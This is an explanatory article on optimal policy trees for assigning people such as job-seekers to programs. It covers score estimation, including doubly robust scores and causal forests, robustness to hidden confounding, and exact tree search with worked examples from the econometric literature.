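# Optimal Policy Trees for Assigning People to Programs

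## What a policy tree is and what it is meant to maximize

A policy tree is a short decision tree that assigns each person to one of several programs. Its questions are about recorded facts, such as the person's age or work history, and every path through them ends in a program. An analyst uses past records and a computer search to choose the questions and programs together, so that the average outcome would be as high as possible if everyone followed the tree. Economists and statisticians developed the method for public services, medicine and marketing, but most of the detailed tests concern job-seekers and training.

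Consider an employment office that must place each new job-seeker in a computer course, a vocational course, a job-search workshop or no program at all. The office wants people to spend as many of the next 24 months in work as possible. An invented tree for it could read like this:

- Did the person work at least 12 of the past 24 months?
  - If yes: is the person 50 or older? Those who are take the computer course. The rest get no program.
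  - If no: does the person hold a vocational qualification? Those who do go to the job-search workshop. The rest take the vocational course.

A caseworker could apply this tree from a printed card, and a job-seeker could check the result.

### Terms and notation

The option of "no program" counts as a program. (Statisticians usually say "treatment" for what an employment office calls a program.) A policy, written π, is any rule that turns a person's recorded features X into a program, whether the rule is a tree, a formula or a lookup table. The end points of a tree are its leaves, and its depth is the largest number of questions on any path from the top to a leaf. The office's tree has depth 2 and four leaves; a tree of depth k has at most 2^k leaves. Zhou, Athey and Wager (2018), in *Offline Multi-Action Policy Learning*, also count the layer of leaves, so they would say the office's tree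 has depth 3.

Each job-seeker has four potential outcomes, one for each program: the months this person would work after the computer course, after the vocational course, and so on. Write Y(d) for the outcome under program d. The policy value is the average outcome if everyone entered the program that the policy names for them:

V(π) = E[Y(π(X))]

where E stands for the average over the population. This is the quantity that a policy tree is meant to maximize.

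The analyst cannot calculate V directly from the records, because the office sees only one of the four potential outcomes for each person. The analyst therefore estimates a score for each person in each program, which is the outcome that person would be expected to have there, and then looks for the tree whose assignments have the highest average score. The scores can use far more information than the tree. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (Bearth, Lechner and colleagues, 2025), a study of unemployed people in Switzerland, uses every feature to estimate the scores, including sensitive ones, but lets the assignment rule depend on a shorter list of "decision-relevant" features.

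A plain average gives a month of work the same weight whoever gets it. An agency that wants different weights can define the outcome Y differently. Kitagawa and Tetenov (2017) point out in *Who should be treated?* that Y can be net of the program's cost, or a transformation of income that gives an extra dollar more weight when it goes to a poor person. Some aims cannot be built into Y. Bearth and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which women gain more from vocational training and men gain more from computer courses. The policy with the highest value then assigns all the women to vocational training and all the men to computer courses, so an office that wants equal access to both has to impose that as a separate requirement.

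The analyst does not search through every conceivable policy. The permitted set is the policy class, for instance all depth-2 trees that use five given features. Regret is what the learned policy π̂ loses against the best member of that class:

R(π̂) = (highest V(π) of any π in the class) − V(π̂)

*Policy Learning I*, an online tutorial on learning such rules in R, simulates 1,000 people with four features, x1 to x4, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. A coin flip decides who gets the program. The program's effect on a person is x2 − 0.5, so the best rule treats only people with x2 above 0.5. That rule has a value of 0.125, while treating everybody and treating nobody both have a value of zero. The software learned a depth-2 tree from half of these people. The tree splits first on x4, which does not change the program's effect, and then on x2, at 0.51 in one branch and 0.46 in the other.

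Under the simulation's formula, the true value of that tree is about 0.1246, and its regret is about 0.0004. The tree misplaces about 2% of people, and the program makes almost no difference to nearly all of them. So a tree can be close to optimal even when its top question is pure noise, and a reader who concluded that x4 matters would be wrong. Low regret guarantees near-optimal outcomes, but it doesn't show that the tree's questions capture the true reasons why people differ.

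### What the past records have to satisfy

In an experiment, people are assigned to programs at random. The assignments in office records result from caseworkers' decisions and people's own choices, so these records can replace an experiment only under some assumptions.

One assumption is that there is no unmeasured confounding ("unconfoundedness"). This means that among people with the same recorded features, which program someone entered is unrelated to their potential outcomes. The assumption fails if caseworkers reserve the vocational course for people who seem motivated but don't record this. Motivated people find work sooner anyway, so the course looks more effective than it is, and the search builds a tree that sends too many people to it.

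Data from GAIN, a Californian welfare-to-work program, show how easily an unrecorded variable can bias an estimate of a program's effect. *Efficient Policy Learning* (Athey and Wager, 2017) uses records on 19,170 people from four counties. The evaluators randomly chose whom to offer the program within each county, so each county is a separate randomized experiment. But the share of people offered the program ranged from 50% to 86% across counties, and average quarterly income among those not offered it ranged from $640 to $1,040. Suppose the county with the 86% share was also the richest, the one with the 50% share was the poorest, the two were equal in size, and the program had no effect. An analyst who pooled them without recording the county would find average quarterly incomes of about $893 with the program and $728 without it, a false gain of $165. Recording the county removes this error.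 But no test on the data can show that every variable related to both program assignment and income has been recorded, and Kitagawa and Tetenov call the assumption "non-testable and often controversial" outside experiments.

Overlap means that people with any given features had some real chance of entering each program. If no native speaker took the language course, the records contain no information about its effect on native speakers, so any score for them is extrapolation. Randomized trials satisfy overlap by design. In office records, it can fail unnoticed, often because an old eligibility rule excluded a whole group.

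The analysis also assumes no spillovers, meaning that each person's outcome depends only on that person's own program. Job training can easily violate this assumption. If an office retrains 500 people as welders in a town with 50 vacancies, each new welder lowers the chances of the others, and this effect will not show up in records from years when the office trained 20. The assumption seems easy to overlook, because the purpose of learning a policy is to move many people at once. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026), a review of the econometric theory, describes an extension by Viviano that lets a person's outcome also depend on what their neighbours in a network receive. The extension needs data on who is connected to whom, and the network must not be too dense. An employment office would have to know who competes with whom for jobs, which it rarely does.

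Finally, the standard theory assumes that the people the policy will serve are like the people in the records. A tree learned from data from boom years may work poorly in a recession, even if all the other assumptions held during the boom.

### How it differs from a prediction tree and a causal tree

Two older kinds of tree have the same form as a policy tree. A prediction tree groups people to minimize the error in its forecasts of an outcome. A causal tree groups them so that the estimated effect of a program differs as much as possible between groups. Neither is designed to maximize policy value, and an invented example shows what can go wrong. It has three equally large groups of job-seekers and one program, a vocational course. The group with the worst prospects benefits least from the course and even loses a little, perhaps because poor health keeps them out of work and the course takes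 time away from their job search.

| Months worked in past 24 | Months worked in next 24, no program | Months worked in next 24, with course | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| 8–15 | 10 | 12 | +2 |
| 16–24 | 13 | 21 | +8 |

If each tree can split only once, on past work, a tree that predicts outcomes without the course splits at 8 months, because an outcome of 4 months is far from outcomes of 10 and 13. This split predicts well, and many offices would use it to give the course to the people with the worst predicted outcomes. The average outcome would then be 8.67 months, which is worse than the 9 months if nobody took the course.

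A causal tree splits at 16 months, which gives the largest difference in average gain, 0.5 below the split and 8 above it. Both gains are positive, so an office that acts on them trains everyone and gets an average of 12 months. The policy tree splits at 8 months, like the prediction tree, but trains only the people above the split, which raises the average to 12.33. This split describes the differences in gains less sharply, but it separates people with a gain of −1 from those with gains of +2 or +8, and only that distinction changes who should be trained.

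With a second question, the causal tree would separate all three groups and lead to the same decision as the policy tree. The two trees can lead to different decisions when only a few questions are allowed, as is usual for a rule that has to fit on a card. Athey and Wager make the same distinction in statistical terms, with methods for estimating individual effects minimizing squared error, while a policy learner should minimize regret.

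Policy trees also differ from ordinary prediction in the data available to train them. Someone who trains a tree to recognise spam has messages already labelled with the right answer. As Kitagawa and Tetenov note, no office has a record of the right program for each past job-seeker, because it saw each person under only one program. The scores therefore have to come first, and the assumptions above matter so much because of this gap in the data.

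### Two benchmarks

A policy value such as 12.33 months means little without a baseline. The one-program-for-all rule, which sends everyone to the program with the best average, provides a floor. In the example, that program is the vocational course, at 12 months, so the policy tree's targeting gain is a third of a month per person. Most of the improvement over doing nothing comes from offering the course at all, rather than from choosing who takes it.

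There is nothing to target if one program is best for everybody, even if some people gain more from it than others. *Policy Learning I* has an example, a survey experiment that asks people whether the government spends too much on either "welfare" or "assistance to the poor". Nearly everyone reacted to the wording in the same direction, so the tutorial had to subtract an artificial penalty of 0.3 from one version to make the best choice differ between people.

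At the other extreme, a black-box scoring policy gives each person the program with the highest estimated score, however complicated the resulting pattern is. Two job-seekers who differ by one month of work history may end up in different programs, and the rule is too complicated to fit on a card. A policy tree assigns everyone in a leaf to the same program, including those who would do better in another one, so it usually has a lower value, by an amount that depends on the case.

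Kitagawa and Tetenov define the first-best rule as the one that would assign everybody correctly given the actual average effect for people with their features. The black-box scoring policy approximates that rule using estimates, so it will also misplace people where the estimates are poor.

Regret, as defined above, does not measure the gap between the tree and the first-best rule. A depth-2 tree has zero regret if no other depth-2 tree does better, but it can still do much worse than an unrestricted rule. Whether regret is the right measure depends on why the class is small. Opocher suggests asking what the policymaker would do with unlimited resources. If they would still choose a simple rule, because the law or the caseworkers require one, then the best simple rule is the fair comparison. If they would choose the first-best rule, regret within the class understates how far the tree falls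 short.

### Where the method comes from

The econometric line begins with Manski's *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations* (2004), which considers a planner who has data from a randomized experiment and gives each group of people the program that did best for that group. Manski asked how finely the planner should divide people into groups. He derived a bound on the worst-case regret, which implies that the planner can safely use more features beyond a certain sample size. In *Who Should Be Treated?* (2018), Kitagawa and Tetenov fixed a class of feasible rules in advance and chose the one with the highest estimated average outcome. Their strongest guarantees were for two programs and known assignment probabilities. In *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2021), Athey and Wager obtained comparable guarantees when those probabilities have to be estimated, using scores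 that combine a model of outcomes with a model of who entered which program. Zhou and colleagues (2023) extended the approach from two programs to any number and provided a search that finds the exact best tree of a given depth.

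## Estimating what each program would do for each person

The tree search uses a table of scores, with one row for each past job-seeker and one column for each program. An analyst can fill in the table with any of three formulas.

### Three formulas

The formulas use two quantities. The first, μ_d(x), is the average outcome that people with features x would have in program d. The second, the entry probability e_d(x), is the chance that someone with those features entered program d (statisticians call it the propensity score). A hat marks an estimate.

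For an outcome-model score, the analyst fits a model to the people who entered program d and uses it to predict the outcome of everybody else in that program too:

outcome-model score = μ̂_d(X)

These scores are stable because chance variation in one person's outcome barely changes the model. But if the model is wrong about a whole group, perhaps because it fits a straight line to a curved relationship, its scores for that group will stay wrong no matter how much data the office collects.

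An inverse-probability-weighted score needs no outcome model:

weighted score = Y / ê_d(X) if the person entered d, and 0 otherwise

Someone who entered a program with probability 0.25 represents four similar people. If she worked 10 months, her score is 40 and the three who went elsewhere score 0, so the four average 10 months. The scores make sense only as part of an average, since nobody can work 40 months in a 24-month period.

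The doubly robust score starts from the model's prediction and corrects it by the observed error:

doubly robust score = μ̂_d(X) + (Y − μ̂_d(X)) / ê_d(X) if the person entered d, and μ̂_d(X) otherwise

Zhou and colleagues compute this score for every program. Suppose the model predicts 6 months of work for a woman who took the vocational course, but she worked 10. If her entry probability was 0.25, her score for the course is 6 + 4/0.25 = 22. If it was 0.013, the score is 6 + 4/0.013, or about 314. Her scores for the other programs are just the model's predictions.

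### Why one right model is enough

Take all the people with features x. A share e_d of them entered the program, and the model missed their outcomes by μ_d − μ̂_d on average. The average doubly robust score in this group is therefore

μ̂_d + (e_d / ê_d) × (μ_d − μ̂_d)

Subtracting the true average μ_d leaves the bias:

bias = (e_d / ê_d − 1) × (μ_d − μ̂_d)

The first factor is zero if the entry probability is right, and the second is zero if the outcome model is right, so either one being right removes the bias. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Covariate Balancing Value Estimation for Optimal Individualized Treatment Rules*, give the same product for the bias in the estimated value of a whole policy, averaged over everyone the policy covers.

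In the following invented example, the true average is 8 months and the true entry probability is 0.25.

| Model predicts | Estimated entry probability | Average outcome-model score | Average weighted score | Average doubly robust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (wrong) | 0.25 (right) | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 (right) | 0.20 (wrong) | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| 6 (wrong) | 0.20 (wrong) | 6 | 10 | 8.5 |
| 6 (wrong) | 0.05 (wrong) | 6 | 40 | 16 |

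When both models are slightly wrong, the doubly robust score is still the closest estimate, but in the last row it is much worse than the plain prediction. The formula shows that when both models are wrong, the correction increases the error whenever the estimated entry probability is less than half the true one.

Zhang and colleagues try to reduce the error from wrong models by choosing entry probabilities so that, after weighting, participants and nonparticipants match on selected features. In their simulations, this helped most when both models were wrong and made little difference otherwise. Matching on more features could make the estimates less stable.

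The product also explains why theorists like this score. Flexible machine-learning models learn slowly because they assume little about the shape of the relationship. Suppose the typical error of each model shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of records. The product of the two errors then shrinks like n^(−1/2). Zhou and colleagues prove that regret falls at this faster rate with doubly robust scores, while the guarantee for weighted scores falls only like n^(−1/4). Halving the bound on regret therefore takes four times as many records with doubly robust scores and sixteen times as many with weighted scores.

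### What an extreme score does to the search

The score of 314 months is arithmetically correct, even though nobody can work more than 24 months out of 24. At an entry probability of 0.013, about one in 77 similar job-seekers took the course. The other 76 each score 6, so the average over all 77 is 10 months. That average depends on how long the one woman who took the course worked. If she had worked 2 months, her score would have been −302 and the average 2.

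In every candidate leaf, the search adds up the scores for each program and picks the program with the highest total (Cussens, Hatamyar and colleagues, 2025, *Fast Learning of Optimal Policy Trees*). If a leaf has 100 people who each score 9 months with no program and 8 with the course, the totals are 900 and 800, so the leaf gets no program. If one person's score for the course were 314 instead, the course total would rise to 1,106, and the tree would send all 100 people to the course.

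Athey and Wager show that, with two programs, the search is equivalent to a weighted vote. Each person votes for the program in which they score higher, with a weight proportional to the difference between their two scores. The woman's difference is 305 months, so she outvotes the other 99 people, whose differences are one month each. The search also tries thousands of thresholds, and some will by chance group together several people with differences as extreme as hers. The scores would still be correct on average over many samples, but the office has only one.

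*Demystify Doubly-Robust Estimation* (2026) concludes that when the groups overlap poorly, extreme probabilities harm doubly robust estimates of an average effect even more than they harm weighted estimates. A more flexible model of program entry may make the problem worse. In a simulation in *Rate doubly robust estimation for weighted average treatment effects* (2025), a combination of several methods gave very low entry probabilities to more of the treated people than a simple regression model did. The regression model produced more reliable confidence intervals for the average effect, and the extreme probabilities are the suspected reason.

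The usual remedy is trimming, which means dropping people whose estimated probability of entering some program is below a cutoff, because the records contain hardly anyone comparable who did enter it. With a cutoff of 0.05, no error is multiplied by more than 20. But the office still has to place people like those dropped, and the tree was fitted without them. It may be better to remove from their options the program that hardly anyone comparable entered. Another remedy keeps everybody and raises small probabilities to the cutoff, which would reduce the score of 314 to 86. This deliberately makes the entry probability wrong, so the score relies on the outcome model being right.

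### Cross-fitting and forests

A model trained on a person's outcome tends to predict that outcome too well. In the extreme case, a model that memorizes its data predicts 10 months for the woman who worked 10. The error is then zero, so the correction is zero too, and the prediction includes her good luck.

Cross-fitting prevents this. With 10,000 records, an analyst might make five groups of 2,000, fit both models on four of the groups, and use them to score the people in the fifth. After five rounds, everyone has scores from models that were trained without their own outcome. Zhou and colleagues need this because their guarantee requires each person's predictions to be independent of that person's outcome. They do not use the procedure to tune or choose models, although it resembles cross-validation.

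Many analysts use a causal forest, which averages a large number of the causal trees described earlier. Hatamyar and Kreif (2023), in *Policy Learning with Rare Outcomes*, set out the steps for two programs:

1. Predict each person's outcome and entry probability from their features, and subtract these predictions from what actually happened.
2. Grow a tree on a random sample of people, splitting where the effect of the program on the leftover outcomes differs most. Repeat this many times (Hatamyar and Kreif grow 2,000 trees).
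3. For a given job-seeker, count how often each past person lands in the same leaf. The people who do so most often get the largest weights.
4. Estimate the job-seeker's effect by comparing the leftover outcomes of these weighted neighbours with and without the program.

Each tree uses a person's data either to choose its splits or to estimate the effects within its leaves, but not both. The analyst can use the forest's estimated effects directly in the search for a policy tree, or first add the correction term to turn them into doubly robust scores.

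The modified causal forest does not use the correction. Bodory, Mascolo and Lechner (2024), in *Enabling Decision-Making with the Modified Causal Forest*, use it to estimate the average outcome under each of several programs. Its splits aim to make these estimates accurate and to reduce the bias from who chose which program by accounting for differences in entry probability. The resulting scores depend only on features, so two people with the same features get the same scores whatever happened to them, and no one gets a score like 314. Bodory and colleagues train the forest on 40% of the data, use another 40% to estimate the scores and learn the tree, and keep the last 20% for testing.

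These scores vary less, but they are still imprecise for any one person. Bodory and colleagues apply the forest to the Oregon health insurance lottery, in which low-income adults won the chance to apply for public insurance. They estimate that winning changed a person's probability of a primary care visit by between −0.13 and +0.37, with a mean of 0.07 and an average standard error of 0.1. In 5,735 seriously ill hospital patients, the estimated effect of a heart catheter on survival ranges from −0.12 to 0.08, with a mean of −0.04 and an average standard error of 0.06. In both cases the average standard error is larger than the size of the average effect. A rule that assigns each person to the program with their highest score will often follow noise and appear to perform better than it does, whereas a tree pools many people in each leaf.

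### Which score to feed the tree

Athey and Wager's argument for doubly robust scores comes from the search itself. To estimate the value of one fixed policy, other methods can do just as well. A search compares a huge number of trees and keeps the one with the highest estimate, so the estimates have to be accurate for all of them at once. With doubly robust scores, they show that expected regret is at most proportional to

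√(complexity of the policy class × variance of the scores / n)

apart from a correction that is usually zero. The guarantee assumes that entry probabilities stay above some fixed floor. It also holds only once n is large enough, and the theorem doesn't tell an office with 3,000 records whether that is enough. The variance in the formula is where scores like 314 do their harm.

Hatamyar and Kreif compared trees learned from doubly robust scores with trees learned from estimated effects, using simulated data where the true effects are known. They generated samples of 500, 1,000 and 5,000 people with ten features, of whom about a quarter received a program. The outcome was harmful and either common (40–55% of people) or rare (2–6%). The program's effect was unrelated to the recorded features, depended on one of them, or depended on several in a complicated way. For each sample, they learned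 one depth-2 tree of each kind.

They measured each tree by its advantage, the difference in average outcome between following the tree and doing the opposite for everyone. The table gives this as a share of the advantage of an ideal rule that treats exactly those who benefit. The last two rows come from their separate check with continuous outcomes, and the rest come from simulations with mild confounding by recorded features.

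| Outcome, and what the effect depends on | Method | 500 people: doubly robust scores | 500 people: estimated effects | 5,000 people: doubly robust scores | 5,000 people: estimated effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, no feature | Causal forest | 40% | 89% | 73% | 99% |
| Common, one feature | Causal forest | 76% | 88% | 93% | 98% |
| Common, several | Causal forest | 38% | 37% | 54% | 58% |
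| Rare, several | Causal forest | 57% | 56% | 73% | 72% |
| Rare, several | NDR learner | 56% | 60% | 74% | 75% |
| Rare, several | BART | 55% | 8% | 72% | 71% |
| Rare (continuous), several | NDR learner | 48% | 32% | 75% | 79% |
| Rare (continuous), several | BART | 16% | 62% | 55% | 82% |

The causal forest's two trees differ most in the first row, where there is nothing to target and everyone should be treated alike. If the effect is nearly the same for everybody, a tree that achieves 40% of the ideal advantage places about 70% of people correctly and 30% wrongly, because it has split on noise. Where the effect depends on several features, the two trees are within a few points of each other.

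In Hatamyar and Kreif's tables, switching from doubly robust (DR) scores to estimated effects cuts the BART result from 55% to 8% with rare outcomes and 500 people. This contradicts their statement that the tree based on estimated effects "always does better than the DR score-based tree".

The simulations also don't cleanly compare doubly robust scores with outcome-model scores. BART (Bayesian additive regression trees) predicts outcomes directly and is the closest of the methods to a pure outcome model. It has both the worst collapse in the table and the largest gain for a complicated effect. The NDR ("normalised doubly robust") learner computes doubly robust scores with weights rescaled to sum to one, then fits a forest that predicts these scores from features. It uses the predictions as its estimated effects, so it averages a score like 314 with those of similar people before the tree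 is fitted. The simulations are therefore better evidence for smoothing the scores than for leaving out entry probabilities.

The trees chose between only two options, and the data had only ten features. Hatamyar and Kreif's own application, to subsidized health insurance and infant deaths in Indonesia, has 64 features and 10,622 births. Hatamyar and Kreif also point out that trees based on estimated effects have no guaranteed limit on regret.

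In that application, the choice of score changes how good a tree appears. Compared with the opposite assignment, one depth-2 tree would prevent about 13 deaths per 1,000 births when judged by doubly robust scores and about 6 when judged by the estimated effects. The simulations suggest that the lower figure is more accurate.

Doubly robust scores can also be implausible for individuals. *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026), which shares its main title with Athey and Wager's 2021 article, studies hepatitis C treatment in patients who also have HIV. According to the scores, every patient who cleared the infection spontaneously would have done best with no treatment or with the treatment that is least effective on average. The paper puts the probability that this is true of all of them near zero. The likely explanation is that a person's unexpected success raises the score for whatever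 option they had. This is a serious problem for a rule that assigns people one by one, but less so for a tree with large leaves, because the scores only need to be right on average within each leaf.

The choice between the two kinds of score probably matters most when the sample is small, few people enter some programs, and effects hardly vary. An office in that position could run the search with both kinds and, if the trees differ, inspect the largest scores first.

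### Hidden confounding and worst-case policies

Double robustness does not protect against variables that nobody recorded. Suppose that among job-seekers with identical records, half are motivated and will work 14 months whether or not they take the vocational course, while the rest will work 6 months either way, so the course has no effect. The caseworkers, who prefer to send motivated people to the course, send 80% of them and 20% of the others.

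Participants then average 12.4 months and non-participants 7.6. Half of these job-seekers take the course, so an estimated entry probability of 0.5 fits the records perfectly, as does an outcome model that predicts 12.4 and 7.6. All three kinds of score still show a gain of 4.8 months that doesn't exist. Cross-fitting and more data would not remove this error, but they would make the analyst more confident in the estimate.

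Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, ask instead which policy does best if the hidden variables are as harmful as they could plausibly be. Their sensitivity parameter Λ (lambda) limits how much those variables can affect program entry. A person's true odds of entering, divided by the odds implied by their recorded features, must be between 1/Λ and Λ. If Λ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. In the example, the recorded odds are 1 to 1, while the true odds are 4 to 1 for motivated people and 1 to 4 for the others, so Λ must be at least 4.

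For any chosen Λ, the worst case for the course gives extra weight to participants who did badly, as far as Λ allows. Jin and colleagues' formulas give these average months of work for the example:

| Λ | Course, worst case | No program, worst case | No program, best case | Worst-case gain from the course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.4 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 11.6 | 7.2 | 8.4 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 7.0 | 10.0 | 0 |

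The office can now maximize either the worst-case gain over no program or the worst-case outcome. Under the first aim, it has no reason to train anyone at Λ = 4, because the course might do nothing. Under the second, it trains everybody, because the worst case is 10 months with the course and 7 without it. Jin and colleagues derive doubly robust scores for both aims, which an analyst can feed into the standard tree-search software.

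The true Λ can't be determined from the records, so someone has to choose a value. Jin and colleagues suggest leaving out each recorded feature in turn and checking how much the estimated odds of entry change. A hidden variable about as important as a recorded one would shift the odds by a similar amount. This is a reasonable way to choose Λ, but a hidden variable could still matter more than any recorded one.

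Allowing for confounding changes the recommendations a great deal in both applications. In the National Job Training Partnership Act study, the standard method would assign nearly everyone to training. As the allowance for confounding grows, the policy narrows to people with more education and lower past earnings. For Head Start, an American preschool program, the standard method enrolls no children, while the robust method favours children from low-income families with less-educated mothers.

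The Head Start reversal can occur under a rule that compares worst-case outcomes, because the outcome without the program is also uncertain. It could not occur under a rule that requires a positive worst-case gain over no program, since raising Λ only lowers that gain. Using the worst case therefore does not always favor no program, and an agency needs to know whether it is maximizing the worst-case outcome or the worst-case gain.

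*Sharp sensitivity bounds and maximin policy learning under violations of principal ignorability* (Park, Lu and Yang, 2026) applies worst-case reasoning to a problem that arises even in randomized trials, which is that people do not always take up what an agency offers them. Park and colleagues want to estimate the effect of the offer on "compliers", who enroll only if they get it, but the people who enroll after an offer include some who would have enrolled anyway. Standard methods assume that the two types have the same average outcomes if their recorded features are the same, and the data can't confirm this.

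The data limit how wrong the assumption can be. If half of the enrolled people are compliers, the compliers' average outcome can't exceed the average for the half with the best outcomes. Park and colleagues use such limits to find decision trees with the highest worst-case outcome among compliers. In the Oregon lottery, even if the assumption is only modestly wrong, the offer may have had no effect on compliers' mental health. If the assumption is further off, the analysis favours offering access to everyone, but it leaves out the cost of access and any limit on places.

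## Finding the best tree of a given depth

Once the table of scores is complete, the remaining step is to find the highest-scoring tree. Nobody knows a fast way to do this for trees of arbitrary depth (the problem is "NP-hard"), but Sverdrup, Kanodia and colleagues (2020) point out in *policytree* that it becomes manageable if the analyst fixes a small depth in advance. Their R package, also called policytree, finds the exact best tree of that depth.

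### The recursion

Exact search rests on a simple observation by Zhou and colleagues. Once the first question is fixed, it divides people into two groups, and the best tree for one group does not depend on what happens in the other, because the total score is just the sum of the two. Write R(d, G) for the highest total score that a tree of depth d can reach in a group G. In the notation of Cussens and colleagues, slightly simplified:

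R(0, G) = the highest, over all programs, of the total score in G

R(d, G) = the highest, over all splits, of R(d−1, left side) + R(d−1, right side)

The first line covers a group with no questions left, where everyone gets the program with the highest total. The second line covers every possible split, which is each combination of a feature and a threshold. For each split, the software finds the best tree with one question fewer on each side and adds the two totals. It records the split with the highest sum at each stage, and these splits make up the tree.

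The invented scores below cover two programs and eight job-seekers, one for each combination of age and past work. The set is small enough to search by hand.

| Months worked in past 24 | Age 30: no program | Age 30: course | Age 55: no program | Age 55: course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| 9 | 8 | 11 | 6 | 9 |
| 15 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| 21 | 17 | 14 | 12 | 16 |

At depth 0, the totals are 78 months with no program and 83 with the course, so everyone takes the course.

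At depth 2, there are four possible first questions. One splits age between 30 and 55, and the other three split past work at different points. Any threshold within the same gap between values gives the same result on these eight people. Zhou and colleagues use the midpoint, so the thresholds are 42.5 years for age and 6, 12 or 18 months for past work.

Take the age question first. Among the four people aged 30, a second split at 6 months gives a total of 46, a split at 12 gives 49, and a split at 18 gives 48. The 49 comes from sending the two people with less work to the course (9 + 11) and giving the other two no program (12 + 17). Among those aged 55, the same three splits give 42, 39 and 40. The best tree that starts with age therefore scores 49 + 42 = 91. The other first questions work the same way:

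| First question | Total if the tree stops there | Best depth-1 trees on the two sides | Total at depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older than 42.5? | 83 | 49 + 42 | 91 |
| Worked more than 6 months? | 83 | 17 + 71 | 88 |
| Worked more than 12 months? | 84 | 34 + 54 | 88 |
| Worked more than 18 months? | 83 | 55 + 33 | 88 |

The winning tree is:

- Is the person older than 42.5?
  - If no: did they work more than 12 of the past 24 months? Those who did get no program. The rest take the course.
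  - If yes: did they work more than 6 of the past 24 months? Those who did take the course. The rest get no program.

The tree misplaces one person. It assigns the 55-year-old with 15 months of work to the course, which gives a score of 9, when no program would give 10. Giving each person their own best program would bring the total score to 92.

The best tree is the one that does best on these scores, including their errors. One leaf of the tree contains a single person. The software allows this on real data too, because its default minimum leaf size is 1, according to its manual, *Package 'policytree'*, by Sverdrup, Kanodia and colleagues. With that default, an exact search can build a leaf around one person with a score of 314 months. Raising the minimum is an easy precaution.

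### Why one question at a time fails

Most software for prediction trees is greedy. It finds the best single split, fixes it, and then repeats the process on each side. In the example above, a greedy search would start with the 12-month question, because 84 is the highest total for a single split. It would finish with 88 months, three fewer than the best tree. The age question looks useless on its own because the course has the higher total in both age groups. It helps only when the next question differs between the young and the old.

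Greedy search can also miss the entire gain. Suppose people are either high or low on each of two features, A and B, and the four resulting groups are equally large. A program adds 1 to the outcome of people who are high on exactly one feature and subtracts 1 from everyone else's.

| Effect of the program | Low on B | High on B |
|---|---|---|
| Low on A | −1 | +1 |
| High on A | +1 | −1 |

Splitting on A leaves two groups in which the program helps half the people and harms the other half, so the average effect in each is zero. Splitting on B gives the same result. No single split beats treating nobody, so a greedy search that stops when no split improves the result would stop immediately. A depth-2 tree that splits on both features treats exactly the half who benefit and gains 0.5 per person.

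On real data, a greedy search would usually find some tiny apparent improvement and continue, but its first question would depend on chance. If that question used an irrelevant feature, no second question could make up for it. Even a relevant feature needs a suitable threshold. Suppose A and B are spread evenly and independently between 0 and 1, and "high" means above 0.5. If the first threshold happens to fall at 0.1 on A, the finished tree can achieve a gain of at most 0.1.

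Zhou and colleagues measured the loss in a simulation with three programs and ten features, only two of which affect the outcome. All the trees had depth 2. The table shows average regret over 400 runs; random assignment had a regret of 0.868.

| People | Exact search, doubly robust scores | Greedy search, doubly robust scores | Exact search, weighted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.128 | 0.492 | 0.212 |
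| 2,500 | 0.039 | 0.194 | 0.215 |

With 1,000 people, the choice of search mattered more than the choice of score. Exact search on the cruder weighted scores had less than half the regret of greedy search on the doubly robust scores. But the regret in the last column hardly changes as the sample grows. The weighted scores relied on a simple regression model of program entry, which probably could not reproduce the curved regions in the simulation. When scores are biased, exact search still finds the tree that is best according to those scores, but that tree may not be the best policy.

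These results come from a single design in which the two features interact. Greedy search would lose much less if the best assignment depended mostly on one feature. It is also fast, which matters when a larger algorithm has to run the search repeatedly. *Distributionally Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* (2020) uses greedy search for that reason, to learn policies meant to perform well when the population changes.

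### How the running time grows

Sverdrup and colleagues give the running time of exact search as

O(P^k N^k (log N + D) + P N log N)

where N is the number of people, P the number of features, D the number of programs and k the depth. The O means that the time grows no faster than this expression, up to a constant factor.

The formula builds on the case of a tree with one question. The software sorts everybody on each feature once, which accounts for the term P N log N. It then moves people one at a time, in sorted order, from the right side of the split to the left and keeps a running total for each program. Each new threshold therefore takes only a few additions per program, however many people there are. For a tree with one more level, the software repeats this procedure at every possible first split. There are about P × N of those, so each extra level multiplies the time by roughly P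 × N.

If the number of people doubles, the search should therefore take four times as long at depth 2 and eight times as long at depth 3. Cussens and colleagues' timings of policytree fit this closely. With 2,000 people, 10 continuous features and three programs, a depth-2 tree took 3.6 seconds and a depth-3 tree took 12.1 hours, about 12,000 times as long. With half as many people, or half as many features, the depth-3 search took about an hour and a half. The number of programs matters far less, since going from two to three raised the time only from 9.3 hours to 12.1.

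If the same ratios held, finding a depth-3 tree for 10,000 people would take about two months, and finding a depth-4 tree for the original 2,000 would take more than 16 years. This is why depth 3 is often the practical limit. The manual recommends exact search for depths of 2 or 3 on data of "moderate" size.

In practice, the number of distinct feature values affects the running time more than the number of people does. A yes/no feature offers one possible split, while an income recorded to the cent may offer thousands. According to the manual, the time grows almost in proportion to N when every feature is binary. But in timings with 60 binary features and two programs, doubling the number of people from 5,000 to 10,000 raised policytree's time at depth 3 from 11.6 minutes to 40.9, a factor of 3.5 instead of 2. This may be partly because of how the software stores its groups. The 2020 paper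 describes a structure that makes it quick to add or remove a person, but Cussens and colleagues found that the program uses sorted lists, where every insertion shifts other entries along. They estimate that policytree spends 25–30% of its time on this shifting.

### What fastpolicytree saves

Cussens and colleagues wrote a second R package, fastpolicytree, which uses the same recursion but avoids much of the computation. It is still guaranteed to find the best tree, and in all their simulations the two packages' trees had identical total scores.

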